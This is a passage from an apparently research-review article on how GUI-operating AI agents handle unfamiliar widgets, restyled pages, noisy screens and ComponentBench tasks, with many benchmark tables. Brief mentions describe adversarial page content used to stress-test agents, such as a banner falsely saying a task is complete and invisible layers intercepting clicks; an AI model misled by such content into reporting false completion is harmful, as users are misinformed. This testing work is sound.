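The average rose at every step, but so did the amount of data, from 2 to 6.5 million examples, so this table alone can't separate the effects of variety and volume. In other runs, the researchers gave the model more training on one kind of data at a time, and it soon stopped improving. They conclude that variety of tasks may matter at least as much as the amount of data.

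Most of the large gains on a test came when the model was first trained on data of the same kind. Adding text examples raised the text score from 6.3% to 31.3%. Some training also helped with other kinds of test, as when the canvas examples raised the score on natural images from 9.5% to 16.7%. But after all five additions, the widget score had risen only from 31.6% to 34.2%, or about one more correct answer. That is within the variation of about 3 points that the researchers report between neighbouring checkpoints. In this experiment, training on a broader range of tasks made the model better at text, tables and drawings, but left it about as good with widgets as before.

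Training may still help with unfamiliar controls. The generated training data covered 20 detailed types of task, yet Phi-Ground-Any solved at least one sample in 27 of CUActSpot's 33 types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model can combine skills. For instance, a model that has learned to select text and to work with images may be able to select text inside an image.

This is a low bar, because each type has only about six samples and one success is enough. The count of 20 also leaves out the OpenCUA recordings, which may have included some of the other types. The researchers treat clicking a filled cell and clicking an empty one as separate tasks, on the grounds that training on one doesn't carry over to the other. If a model can't transfer what it learned between two tasks that similar, it probably won't do well with a dial it has never seen.

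They also gave Phi-Ground-Any further training on click tasks from common applications. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its CUActSpot average fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. The extra click data apparently made the model better at standard widgets, where its score rose from 44.7% to 52.6%, and worse at the other four kinds of target, which account for the entire fall in the average. This trade-off isn't inevitable. *Beyond Clicking* (2026) reports that training on 161,000 examples of dragging across text improved that skill while click performance held steady. Developers can also rebalance the data they have, as *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) does by drawing a fixed share of each training batch from the rarer actions.

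### Does scarce data explain the failures?

Zhang and colleagues present the link between scarce data and failure as a hypothesis. Agents have seen few complex interactions and often fail at them, but complex interactions are also harder. If a model placed each point correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete 64% of drags, which need two points, and 26% of drawings that need six. It would therefore fail more often at drags than at clicks even if it had seen equal numbers of both in training.

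Bout and colleagues ran a better test for drags by adding the missing data and measuring the effect. They generated 3.5 million training tasks that involved highlighting text, selecting cells, resizing objects or moving sliders. Training on these tasks raised one Qwen model's score from 2.3% to 35.3% on new examples of the same four kinds. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they tested, scored 27.7%. The Qwen model had clearly done badly at first partly because it lacked suitable training data.

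The results for cell selection complicate this explanation. The training set contained nearly a million cell tasks and 571,000 slider tasks, yet the trained model reached only 13.2% on cells, compared with 62.8% on sliders. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.2% on cells without this training. The amount of training data for an action therefore doesn't predict success very well, and a stronger general model can do better without targeted examples. Bout and colleagues drew the training and test tasks from the same generators, so the gains show that a model can learn these four actions, but not whether it could perform a fifth that it hadn't been trained on.

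Even if a scarcity of training examples explains the failures on drags, a rare action is a different problem from a novel widget. Most of CUActSpot and all of DragOn test established conventions that are rare in training data, such as dragging a cell's corner to copy a formula. A developer can fix that scarcity by generating more spreadsheets to train on. The hand-drawn dial follows no established convention, so training would have to produce a general ability to work out what a control does, which neither experiment measures.

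If the scarcity hypothesis is right, and models do badly even on well-known operations that are rare in their training data, then they have probably learned many controls case by case. A one-off widget would be the extreme case, because the data would contain no examples of it. This inference is reasonable, but it would be wrong for a model that had learned general principles from enough different controls, and varied training might eventually produce such a model.

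### Do models cope with new applications and interface styles?

Work on generalisation offers some evidence that what models learn about ordinary controls carries over. The T2T-8B model learned only from tutorial videos, with no training data from the benchmarks, yet its score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 50.3% to 57.9%, and on icons alone from 20.7% to 30.3%. However, many of the benchmark's programs may have appeared in the videos, which cover 5,696 applications, including Excel and Visual Studio Code.

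Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-AC*, trained models on one platform after another and tested them on every platform. After training on phone screens alone, SeeClick located 20.4% of text targets and 25.7% of icons on web pages. Desktop training raised these figures to 67.2% and 44.3%, still without any web training data. Web training then added only 2 points for text but 9 for icons. One would expect this if platforms share many conventions and icons vary more between them.

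Lin and colleagues also find that when the interface changes, a model in training keeps giving confident answers that fit the old layout, while the correct answers for the new one start out with low probability and are rarely reinforced. Their remedy penalises confident mistakes more heavily and raises the probability of rare correct answers faster. It averaged 84.0% accuracy on the first version of the ScreenSpot test, compared with 81.7% for the best earlier method, but the test's targets were all ordinary controls. Varying the appearance of the training pages may not be enough either, since Wang and colleagues' attempt to fine-tune a model on restyled pages failed.

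Other researchers let the agent learn about an application after encountering it. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) studies this on phones and cites earlier work in which further training on a new app improved performance on that app. Because a large dataset can still have poor coverage, *UI-Mate* (2026) lets a person or another agent record a demonstration for the agent to use as a guide. A recording of someone turning the hand-drawn dial would supply the rule that the picture leaves out, but someone would first have to know that the agent needed it.

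## Do agents fail when only the look of the interface changes?

If models learn many controls case by case, they should struggle when a familiar control appears in an unfamiliar style. Researchers can test this by changing how a page looks while keeping the task and the controls' behaviour the same. Three recent studies did roughly this. Style changes usually lowered average performance only slightly, but they changed many individual results, and a dark theme made one agent fail almost completely.

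### Restyling the same web pages

Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from recorded tasks on real websites. Each step had one correct element to find. They had saved copies of the pages, so they could edit the code and take new screenshots. The idea of varying appearance comes from robotics, where engineers randomise textures and lighting in a simulator so that a robot learns to ignore them.

| Version of the page | What the researchers changed |
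|---|---|
| Original | Nothing |
| Restyled | A randomly chosen visual style, such as "neobrutalism" or "glassmorphism", and a shuffled order of buttons |
| Zoomed out | The whole page at 70% of its size |
| Small text | Text at 80% of its size, but no smaller than 11 pixels |

Each step came with two instructions. One named the target, as in "click on 'Submit' button", and the other gave its position, as in "click on the button above 'Email'". The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without written reasoning, so each altered version gives 4,680 comparisons with the original page. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base for the other two models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds heavy training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B adds further training that rewards clicks inside the target.

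The study measured both the flip rate, which is the share of matched cases whose outcome changes in either direction, and the net change, which is the difference in average success. If 8 out of 100 cases go from right to wrong and 7 go from wrong to right, the flip rate is 15% but the net change is a loss of only 1 point, which is almost exactly the effect restyling had.

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
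|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Zoomed out | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| Small text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Restyling and zooming flipped similar numbers of answers, but zooming turned twice as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Zooming lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the kind of instruction. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, compared with 1 of 12 for restyling and none for small text.

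Restyling lowered the three models' scores by 1.3, 2.8 and 2.4 points in the everyday case, where the instruction names the target. Its net effect on instructions about position was close to zero. These are still small losses for a change that affects the whole page.

The flip rate is harder to interpret. If a model's output involves any randomness, some answers will change even when the model sees the same screenshot twice, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Slightly smaller text flipped more than a tenth of the answers, which suggests that many of them were close calls that any small change could flip. The flip rates under restyling fit this explanation. They were 9% to 11% when the instruction named the target, but 19% to 22% when it gave a position, which was a much harder task for the models.

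### When the instruction gives a position

Changing the instruction had a far larger effect than changing the page. The table shows how often each model found the target on the original pages.

| Model | Target named | Target described by position | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 |

In "click on the button above 'Email'", the only quoted word belongs to a different element, so a model that just looks for matching text will go to the wrong place. The model also has to work out which button is above "Email", so the scores alone can't separate dependence on labels from poor spatial reasoning. Reasoning was part of the difficulty, since UI-TARS's score dropped 63 points when it answered directly and 49 when it reasoned in writing first. The weakness also depends on training, since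 GTA1, which is UI-TARS with further training, found almost twice as many of these targets.

Wang and colleagues connect these errors to the "white rectangle problem". They argue that models identify controls by shape, colour and position instead of function, as in the mix-up between the formula bar and the search bar. In another example, the model had to type "bed sheets queen" into a search box but selected a pale button with faint text. Text-matching errors, such as clicking a field's label instead of the field, are similar because the model selects something that resembles the instruction without checking that it is the right kind of control.

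The researchers chose these examples from the failures and don't count how often each kind occurred. One example also suggests that models rely on more than an icon's shape. A model told to click the button above a date identified a grey heart and reasoned that clicking it would save the activity to the user's favourites, which nobody had asked for. The model had evidently learned what a heart icon usually does, and this led it away from the instruction.

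The restyling results are also evidence against a strong version of the white rectangle problem. If the models relied mainly on shape and colour, changing the visual style of every page should have lowered scores by more than 1.2 points. The loss was probably small because the words stayed on the page and the instructions quoted them, so a model could find a button labelled "Submit" by its label, whatever it looked like.

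### Did the models memorise positions?

Wang and colleagues go further and claim that models memorise where elements tend to appear. Their evidence is that on zoomed-out pages, models sometimes clicked where the target would be at full size. The models don't see the full-size page during the test, so they would have to have learned these positions from similar pages in training.

However, zooming out also shrinks elements. A button 40 pixels high becomes 28 pixels high and covers about half its former area, which makes it harder to see and to hit. The browser window usually shows more of the page too, so there are more elements that the model could confuse with the target. The researchers don't report how many clicks landed on the old position, or how many would have landed there by chance.

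The restyled pages offer a better test because their buttons were also shuffled. A model that had memorised positions should have made many new mistakes on them and few corrections, but the split was fairly even, with 378 new mistakes and 320 corrections. This isn't decisive either, since Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 390 targets moved. Their data show that these models work less well on pages at a smaller scale. Showing that memorised positions are the cause would require moving targets without resizing them and counting the clicks that land where they used to be.

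### Training on altered pages

An obvious remedy is to train a model on pages in many styles. Wang and colleagues tried this on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with low-rank fine-tuning, a method that takes little compute. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it, here equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. The last two columns of the table are for instructions that name the target.

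| Extra training | Accuracy on original pages | Flip rate when restyled | Net loss when zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 11.2% | 5.6 points |
| 6,500 restyled examples | 63.1% | 14.0% | 5.8 points |
| 6,500 examples of all three changes | 63.1% | 14.1% | 5.5 points |
| 24,935 mixed examples, three passes | 61.4% | 15.6% | 5.9 points |
| 25,000 examples from public datasets | 62.9% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

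None of the training helped. After the model was trained on restyled pages, its answers on such pages were slightly less consistent than before, and the longest training also lowered its accuracy on the original pages. Training on ordinary data from public datasets did no better, which suggests that the altered pages weren't the main problem. The addition to the network may be too small to learn much about appearance. Wang and colleagues say that their result applies to this training recipe and doesn't rule out fixing the problem through training.

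### Whole tasks in restyled apps

In everyday use, an agent has to complete a task, and it can sometimes recover from a bad click. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks in six small apps whose look the researchers could change: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A program then checked the app's data to see whether the agent had made exactly the right change.

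Each task ran in the default version of the apps, three versions with a changed appearance, and four with changed content. The next table gives average success in the versions where only the appearance changed, for the six models named in the detailed results.

| Model | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 77% | 76% | 69% |
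| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 42% | 43% | 5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret because each average rests on only a few runs per task. GPT-4o succeeded at forwarding a message in 7% of runs with the default version and 43% with the script font, but those percentages could be 1 run out of 14 and 3 out of 7. The obvious exception is UI-TARS, which fell from 41% to 5% under the dark theme. It was also the only model in the table that worked from screenshots alone. The others also received the accessibility tree, and changing the colours doesn't alter the tree's roles and names.

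The dark theme seems to have disrupted UI-TARS's navigation. The agent opened an app unrelated to the task in half of its runs, compared with 5% in the default version, and it repeated actions in loops nearly twice as often. An agent that opens the wrong app can fail before it reaches the control it needs, so the low score is weak evidence of how well UI-TARS handles individual widgets.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest low contrast as a possible cause. Their own test of screen resolutions makes this less likely.

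| Screen resolution | Default | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

UI-TARS handled the dark theme at the two lower resolutions, where the colours were presumably the same. The failure therefore came from the combination of theme and resolution, and nobody has explained why that combination caused it.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it well either. Dark themes are common, and UI-TARS had no trouble with an ornate script font that few apps would use. In a smaller test with the to-do list, it succeeded every time with the popular fonts Inter and Open Sans but only a third of the time with Roboto, also among the most widely used web fonts. The test had only three tasks, so the Roboto result may be chance. If it's real, even a very conventional look can make the agent less reliable.

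### Changes of content

The other four versions in Ullrich and colleagues' study kept the default look but changed the words. One was in German, and the other three contained long, misleading or adversarial descriptions. An adversarial description might be a banner announcing that the task is already complete.

| Model | Default | German | Long | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
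| GPT-4o | 78% | 79% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 42% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 2% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% | 14% | 23% | 10% |

The study's best-known figure, that Kimi-VL's success ranged from 63% down to 4% across versions of the apps, is poor evidence that restyling alone makes an agent fail. The range combines changes of appearance and content, and it leaves out the tasks that Kimi-VL never completed in any version. With all tasks included, its scores ran from 12% to 29% when the look changed and from 2% to 21% when the content changed. Its worst results came from German text, which is a reading problem, and adversarial descriptions, which mislead the agent.

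Newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were already fairly stable across styles, although the accessibility tree may explain much of this. With only screenshots, GPT-4o completed 11% of a set of simple tasks in both the default and the dark version, but a score that low left little room for a dark theme to reduce it.

### Newer models on noisy screens

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each of its 207 web and phone tasks had a clean version and a version with one of 42 kinds of "noise", such as slow loading, misleading labels and pop-ups. Each agent had three attempts of at most ten steps and passed if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 also judged the results, and in a pilot study its judgments matched those of human judges in 94% of cases.

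The losses below are relative, so a fall from 40% to 20% would be a loss of 50%. They cover all kinds of noise together. Claude Computer Use ran on Opus 4.8, and the other agents ran on GPT-5.5.

| Agent | What it receives | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus (web) | Text from its tools, no screenshot | 13.8% |
| Self-Operating Computer (desktop) | Screenshot only | 16.6% |
| Claude Computer Use (desktop) | Screenshot only | Between 13.8% and 42.9% |
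| Browser-Use (web) | Screenshot and page structure | Between 13.8% and 42.9% |
| WebVoyager (web) | Marked screenshot and element text | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | 35.8% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot and element list | 78.6% |

Relative losses can exaggerate the differences between agents. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%, so both lost about 14 percentage points. The phone results come from only 35 tasks, of which AppAgent completed 14 in the clean version and 3 in the noisy one.

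Only part of this loss comes from appearance. Visual noise lowered the agents' performance by 16.0% on average, the smallest drop among the four categories. Changes in how the interface responds to actions lowered it by 23.1%, misleading or contradictory content by 26.7%, and delays and interruptions by 35.3%.

Even the visual category includes more than restyling. Some changes affect only the look of a page, such as a different font, low-contrast text, tight spacing, inverted brightness or blur. Others add an obstacle, such as a cookie banner, an autoplaying video, or a pop-up with a tiny close button. Another adds an invisible layer that intercepts the agent's clicks without changing how the page looks.

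The few results for individual kinds of noise suggest that the obstacles caused most of the drop in performance. Blurring a page and removing its colour had almost no effect, but when a second web page was embedded inside the first, the agents failed every task they had completed in the clean version. Each kind of noise was tested on only about five tasks on average, so either result could change a good deal in a larger test.

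In the study, agents that choose screen coordinates, including the two that work from screenshots alone, lost relatively little performance under visual noise, while Browser-Use and AppAgent, which select listed elements, lost more. This also suggests that unfamiliar looks are not the main problem, since they would be expected to hurt the coordinate-based agents more. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways.

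Visual noise changed how agents worked even when they succeeded. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they needed to add, remove or replace to turn an agent's clean run into its noisy run, then divided that count by the length of the clean run. The ratio was 1.15 for visual noise, the highest of the four categories. This ratio doesn't measure confusion directly, because some changes are necessary, such as closing a pop-up before continuing, and two clean runs of the same task can also differ.

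### One agent on many people's screens

People set their own zoom, text size, theme and language, and websites redesign their pages or show different layouts to different visitors. A company that tests its agent on one standard screen may get a fair estimate of average performance but still not know which tasks the agent will complete for a particular user.

Wang and colleagues found that, across all models and instructions, about 12% of the answers that were right on the original pages became wrong on the restyled ones, and about 22% of the wrong answers became right. An agent that someone relies on for one form may therefore stop working on it after a redesign, even though the agent's average score has barely changed.

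Running the same test repeatedly on one version of an app won't reveal this problem. Ullrich and colleagues found that the success of UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL varied more than twice as much across versions as between runs of one version, although their versions differed in content as well as style. The best resolution can also depend on the theme. For UI-TARS, the highest resolution worked best in the default theme and by far the worst in the dark one, so a developer who tuned the agent in the default theme would have chosen the worst resolution for dark mode users.

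### What restyling can show about unconventional widgets

Restyling tests how agents handle an unfamiliar look when the behaviour stays the same. The checkbox redrawn as a light bulb is an example, but it loses the checkbox's familiar shape, and none of the three studies redrew a control so completely. A restyled "Submit" button was still labelled "Submit", and a to-do list in a script font was still a list with the same words. In the probability model, restyling weakens the evidence from a control's look but leaves the printed text and the instruction, which are often enough to identify the control.

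Many of the changes were also conventional, such as dark themes, popular fonts and 70% zoom. When an agent fails on these, the cause is probably something other than unconventional design. The failures are still a practical problem, but they are weak evidence that agents depend on convention.

The results are even weaker evidence about controls that behave in unusual ways. An agent that ignored colour and font would do well on restyled pages but could still fail on a delete button that the user has to hold down, because that button looks ordinary.

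## Which widgets defeat agents, and at which step?

Restyling experiments change how controls look but not how they work. Guan and colleagues took another approach with ComponentBench, which tests agents on one widget at a time, across 97 types, to see where they go wrong. Many of the widgets that agents failed most often are familiar controls that a person can operate with one or two mouse movements. With sliders, for example, agents usually found the right control but couldn't set it to the right value.

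### Four steps at which an interaction can fail

To use a widget, an agent has to get four things right.

1. It has to recognise the control and, if the screen has several like it, pick the one that the task concerns.
2. It has to know the procedure, for example that a table cell needs a double-click before it accepts typing.
3. It has to execute the movement, so that the pointer lands in the right place and a drag also ends in the right place.
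4. It has to commit the result. Some widgets take effect at once, while others wait for the user to press Apply, OK or Enter.

Unconventional design mostly affects the first two steps. The checkbox redrawn as a light bulb is harder to recognise, and the delete button that the user must hold down requires an unusual procedure. A thin slider is difficult only at the third step.

A mistake at any step can make the whole task fail, so success rates alone don't show which step went wrong.

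### How ComponentBench tests a widget

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote 30 task specifications for each widget type, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turned them into working web pages. Nearly all the pages use widgets from Ant Design, MUI or Mantine, three popular component libraries. A person then did each of the 2,910 tasks twice, which exposed broken tasks and provided a reference run. The reference runs averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. Two other people later attempted 278 of the tasks and completed every one.

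One page, for example, shows three similar small tables, headed Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and press that table's Apply button. A program then checks that the Invoices table has both filters in effect and the other two tables have none. An agent that selects the right values but doesn't press Apply fails.

Guan and colleagues tested seven models, with a limit of 20 steps per task. Most of the models attempted the tasks with four forms of input: pixels alone, set-of-marks, a screenshot with the accessibility tree, and Browser-Use, a separate program that provides a screenshot and information from the page's code. Browser-Use also lets the model send up to four actions per step, or 80 per task, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

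The researchers also ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks. Overall success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs, but when the models were given only pixels, 9% to 17% of tasks had a different outcome the second time, even though the pages hadn't changed. In Wang and colleagues' restyling experiment, 15% of answers flipped. The models and tasks were different, but much of that 15% may have been ordinary variation between runs.

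### Widgets that are easy for people and hard for agents

The table shows success rates for eight of the 14 widget families, averaged over six models. It leaves out UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which the researchers tested only with pixels.

| Family | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree | Set-of-marks | Pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and navigation (buttons, links, tabs) | 97.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
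| Overlays (pop-ups, tooltips) | 96.4% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| Discrete choice (checkboxes, switches) | 97.2% | 85.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Disclosure (accordions, splitters) | 80.1% | 76.0% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| Date and time | 83.4% | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Advanced editors (rich text, code) | 83.6% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 61.9% |
| Continuous precision (sliders, colour pickers) | 74.0% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
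| Drag and drop | 29.7% | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 47.7% |

Nine widget types took people two steps or fewer on average, but agents succeeded with them less than 60% of the time. These are eight of them.

| Widget | What the user does | People's average steps | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizable columns | Drag the border between two column headings | 1.7 | 24.4% |
| Window splitter | Drag the bar between two panes | 1.3 | 38.3% |
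| Range slider | Set a lower and an upper limit | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Meter | Drag a bar to a value | 1.6 | 46.5% |
| Opacity slider | Set how transparent a colour is | 1.5 | 50.0% |
| Kanban board | Drag a card to another place | 1.4 | 52.1% |
| Native dropdown | Choose from the browser's own menu | 1.4 | 53.1% |
| Two linked lists | Drag an item from one list to the other | 1.7 | 56.9% |

The ninth is a list that the user reorders by dragging, at 57.5%. No widget type was hard for people but easy for agents.

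Most of these widgets are conventional, and they all involve dragging. Drags are scarce in training data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why agents do badly on such actions. The need for precision is another likely cause. As GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks, it rated each one on seven kinds of difficulty, and the need for precision correlated most strongly with failure, at 0.44. The correlation for "semantic observability", which apparently concerns how much of a control's state and meaning the page exposes, was only 0.13. This is only weak evidence that signifiers matter little, because standard widgets usually have good ones.

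Column borders and splitters can be hard to recognise as well as hard to hit. A column border may be visible only as a thin line. People often discover that they can drag it when the mouse pointer changes to a double-headed arrow, but the software that ran most of these tests doesn't show a pointer. An agent therefore has to know in advance that column borders are movable. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the missing pointer may have lowered scores.

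The dropdown is an exception, since it is among the most conventional controls on the web and needs no dragging. Agents may fail on it because browsers draw the open menu outside the page, so it may be missing from the screenshot. If so, an agent could know how a dropdown works and still be unable to see the options.

### How much the form of input matters

Six of the seven models attempted the same tasks with all four forms of input, so the next table shows the effect of the input separately from the difficulty of the widgets.

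| Model | Pixels | Set-of-marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6% | – | – | – |

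GPT-5 mini scored 34 points lower when it had to work from pixels instead of the accessibility tree. Set-of-marks, which removes the need to point at controls but doesn't describe what they do, brought its score back up to 78.5%. Evidently, most of the model's trouble with pixels came from finding controls and clicking them accurately, and relatively little came from lacking descriptions of their functions.

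GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels than with the tree, and both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini did worse with set-of-marks than with pixels alone. Guan and colleagues suggest that the numbers clutter the screen for a model that can already point accurately. A stronger model may therefore gain little from help with pointing on ordinary widgets.

Drag-and-drop tasks don't follow the overall pattern. Agents completed 72% of them with the tree but only 32% with set-of-marks, although both let the agent name an element instead of giving coordinates. The marks may have left out some draggable items or drop targets. Browser-Use did worst, at 30%, because its actions can't reproduce a real drag on some pages, such as Kanban boards. For sliders and other precise controls, the tree was no better than pixels, which makes sense because an element's number can identify the slider but not a position on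 it, such as 42%.

Clutter had a similar effect to taking away structure. On pages with medium clutter, success with pixels was 14.3 points lower than on pages with none, while success with the tree was only 0.2 points lower. The cluttered pages contained different tasks, so they could have been harder for other reasons, but then scores with the tree should have fallen too. GPT-5.4 scored higher with pixels than with the tree on pages without clutter (86.1% vs. 81.6%), but lower on pages with medium clutter (72.6% vs. 82.3%). Tight spacing also lowered scores more with pixels (13.6 points) than with the tree (4.5 points).

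### A slider, a grid and an Apply button

The four steps are easier to see in individual failures than in averages. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini worked from pixels on a table of three servers, each with a load meter, and had to drag Server B's meter to 42%. It chose the right row from the start and moved the bar, so it had recognised the control and knew the procedure. But the bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. The agent's larger drags missed the value, and it made smaller and smaller adjustments until it reached the step limit with the meter at about 28%.

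This meter is a little unconventional because it can be dragged, while meters normally just display a value. But the instruction mentioned dragging, and the agent dragged the meter without difficulty, so the failure was in execution.

A model's answer format can make such tasks harder. The Gemini models in the study give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000. If they use only whole numbers, neighbouring horizontal positions are 1.28 pixels apart on the 1280-pixel-wide screen, which is more than one percentage point on this meter.

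In editable grids, which are tables whose cells the user can change, Guan and colleagues found that agents identified the correct row but couldn't open it for editing, or didn't save the change in the way the grid required. Suppose an agent has to change a price from 20 to 25. It clicks the correct cell, which selects it, and types "25", but nothing happens because this grid opens a cell only on a double-click. If the agent does open the cell, it may lose the change by clicking elsewhere, because the grid saves only when the agent presses Enter. Telling it to "double-click the cell, type 25 and press Enter" would probably fix this. Such an instruction wouldn't have helped with the meter, because the agent already knew what to do.

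In the Invoices task, an agent can fail at the last step. If it chooses "Late" and "EUR" and then stops, both values appear on the screen and the task looks finished, but the filters haven't taken effect. The instruction includes pressing Apply, so an agent that doesn't press it has overlooked part of the instruction or wrongly concluded that the work was done. If the instruction left this out, the task would also test whether the agent knows that the widget's selections must be applied.

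Some failures are easy to assign to the wrong step. GPT-5 mini had to drag a role called "Editor" from one list to another. Its first drag worked, but it started one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. The model later moved Editor as well but never removed Admin. In another run, GPT-5.4 mini had to arrange the cards on a Kanban board to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the board already matched, and spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished, so the run doesn't show whether it could drag a card.

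### Two counts of the failures

Guan and colleagues classified the failures in two ways. First, a program initially categorized 8,864 failed runs by five models according to the type of widget, so a failure on a slider began as a calibration error, and then changed the category if the recorded actions pointed to something else. Second, GPT-5.4 read the action logs and screenshots of 2,752 failed runs by one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and labelled the main cause of each.

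The next table arranges their categories by step. "Lost state" means, for example, that a menu closed or a text selection disappeared before the agent had finished.

| Step | Category | Program, five models | GPT-5.4, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Wrong target or wrong copy of a widget | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Know the procedure | Widget-specific procedure missing | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Execute | Continuous calibration error | 20.2% | no category |
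| Execute | Drag execution failure | 4.3% | no category |
| Execute | Lost state | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Commit | Missing commit | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Unclear | Repetition without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Unclear | Wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Unclear | Other | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The categories match the steps only roughly. For example, the Editor run counts as a wrong target, although the agent may have recognised the row correctly and pointed slightly too high. An agent may lose a menu because it doesn't know what makes the menu close, which would be a gap in procedural knowledge. Repetition usually results from another mistake.

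The "procedure missing" category is the most relevant to unconventional widgets. It covers cases where the agent has found the control but doesn't know how to work it, which is also the problem with a familiar-looking widget that behaves unusually. The two counts differ on how common this is, at 9.6% and 24.1%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may know fewer procedures than the other four models, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. If its 2,752 failures are also part of the larger count, and GPT-5.4 labelled them correctly, they include about 663 of the roughly 851 missing procedures. The other four models would then have only about 188 in more than 6,000 failures, or 3%.

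The categories explain more of the difference between the two counts. GPT-5.4 had no category for calibration or drag errors, so it had to put those failures in other categories, probably including missing procedures. Removing both categories from the program's count raises the share of missing procedures from 9.6% to 12.7%, which is still only about half of GPT-5.4's figure.

The two methods also use different evidence. The program could check whether an agent had touched the right control, sent a drag, typed a value or repeated a position. It couldn't read the agent's reasoning, and its starting categories made it less likely to recognise a missing procedure on widgets such as sliders. GPT-5.4 had access to much more evidence, but it could mistake a clumsy attempt for not knowing how to use the widget. Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to find fault with 20 of the diagnoses, changed five.

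The true figure may well lie between the two counts, but neither method is reliable enough to guarantee this. Missing procedures caused only a small share of all attempts to fail, about 2% by the program's count and 7% by GPT-5.4's.

These percentages apply only to standard widgets. Guan and colleagues excluded bespoke widgets from the benchmark, and their instructions for writing tasks also ruled out tricks such as invisible elements. When an agent lacks the right procedure in ComponentBench, it either hasn't learned the conventional one or doesn't apply it. A bespoke widget has no conventional procedure, so the agent would have to work one out. Failures of this kind would probably be more common on bespoke widgets, but ComponentBench can't show how much more common.

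### Harder tasks and stronger models

A harder suite, ComponentBench-Core, has 912 new tasks that focus on the interaction types that agents still found difficult, with additions such as disabled states and advanced controls. People needed an average of 5.2 steps per task.

| Model | Input | Success | Success within the number of steps a person took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Browser-Use | 84.5% | 51.5% |
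| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pixels | 65.4% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Pixels | 60.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Browser-Use | 57.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pixels | 37.7% | 22.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best with pixels but still failed more than a third of the tasks. It averaged 67.4 seconds per completed task, compared with 7.1 seconds for a person. Resizing its screenshots from 1280 by 720 pixels to 1024 by 768, the resolution Anthropic recommends, reduced the horizontal detail available for placing a handle or a column border.

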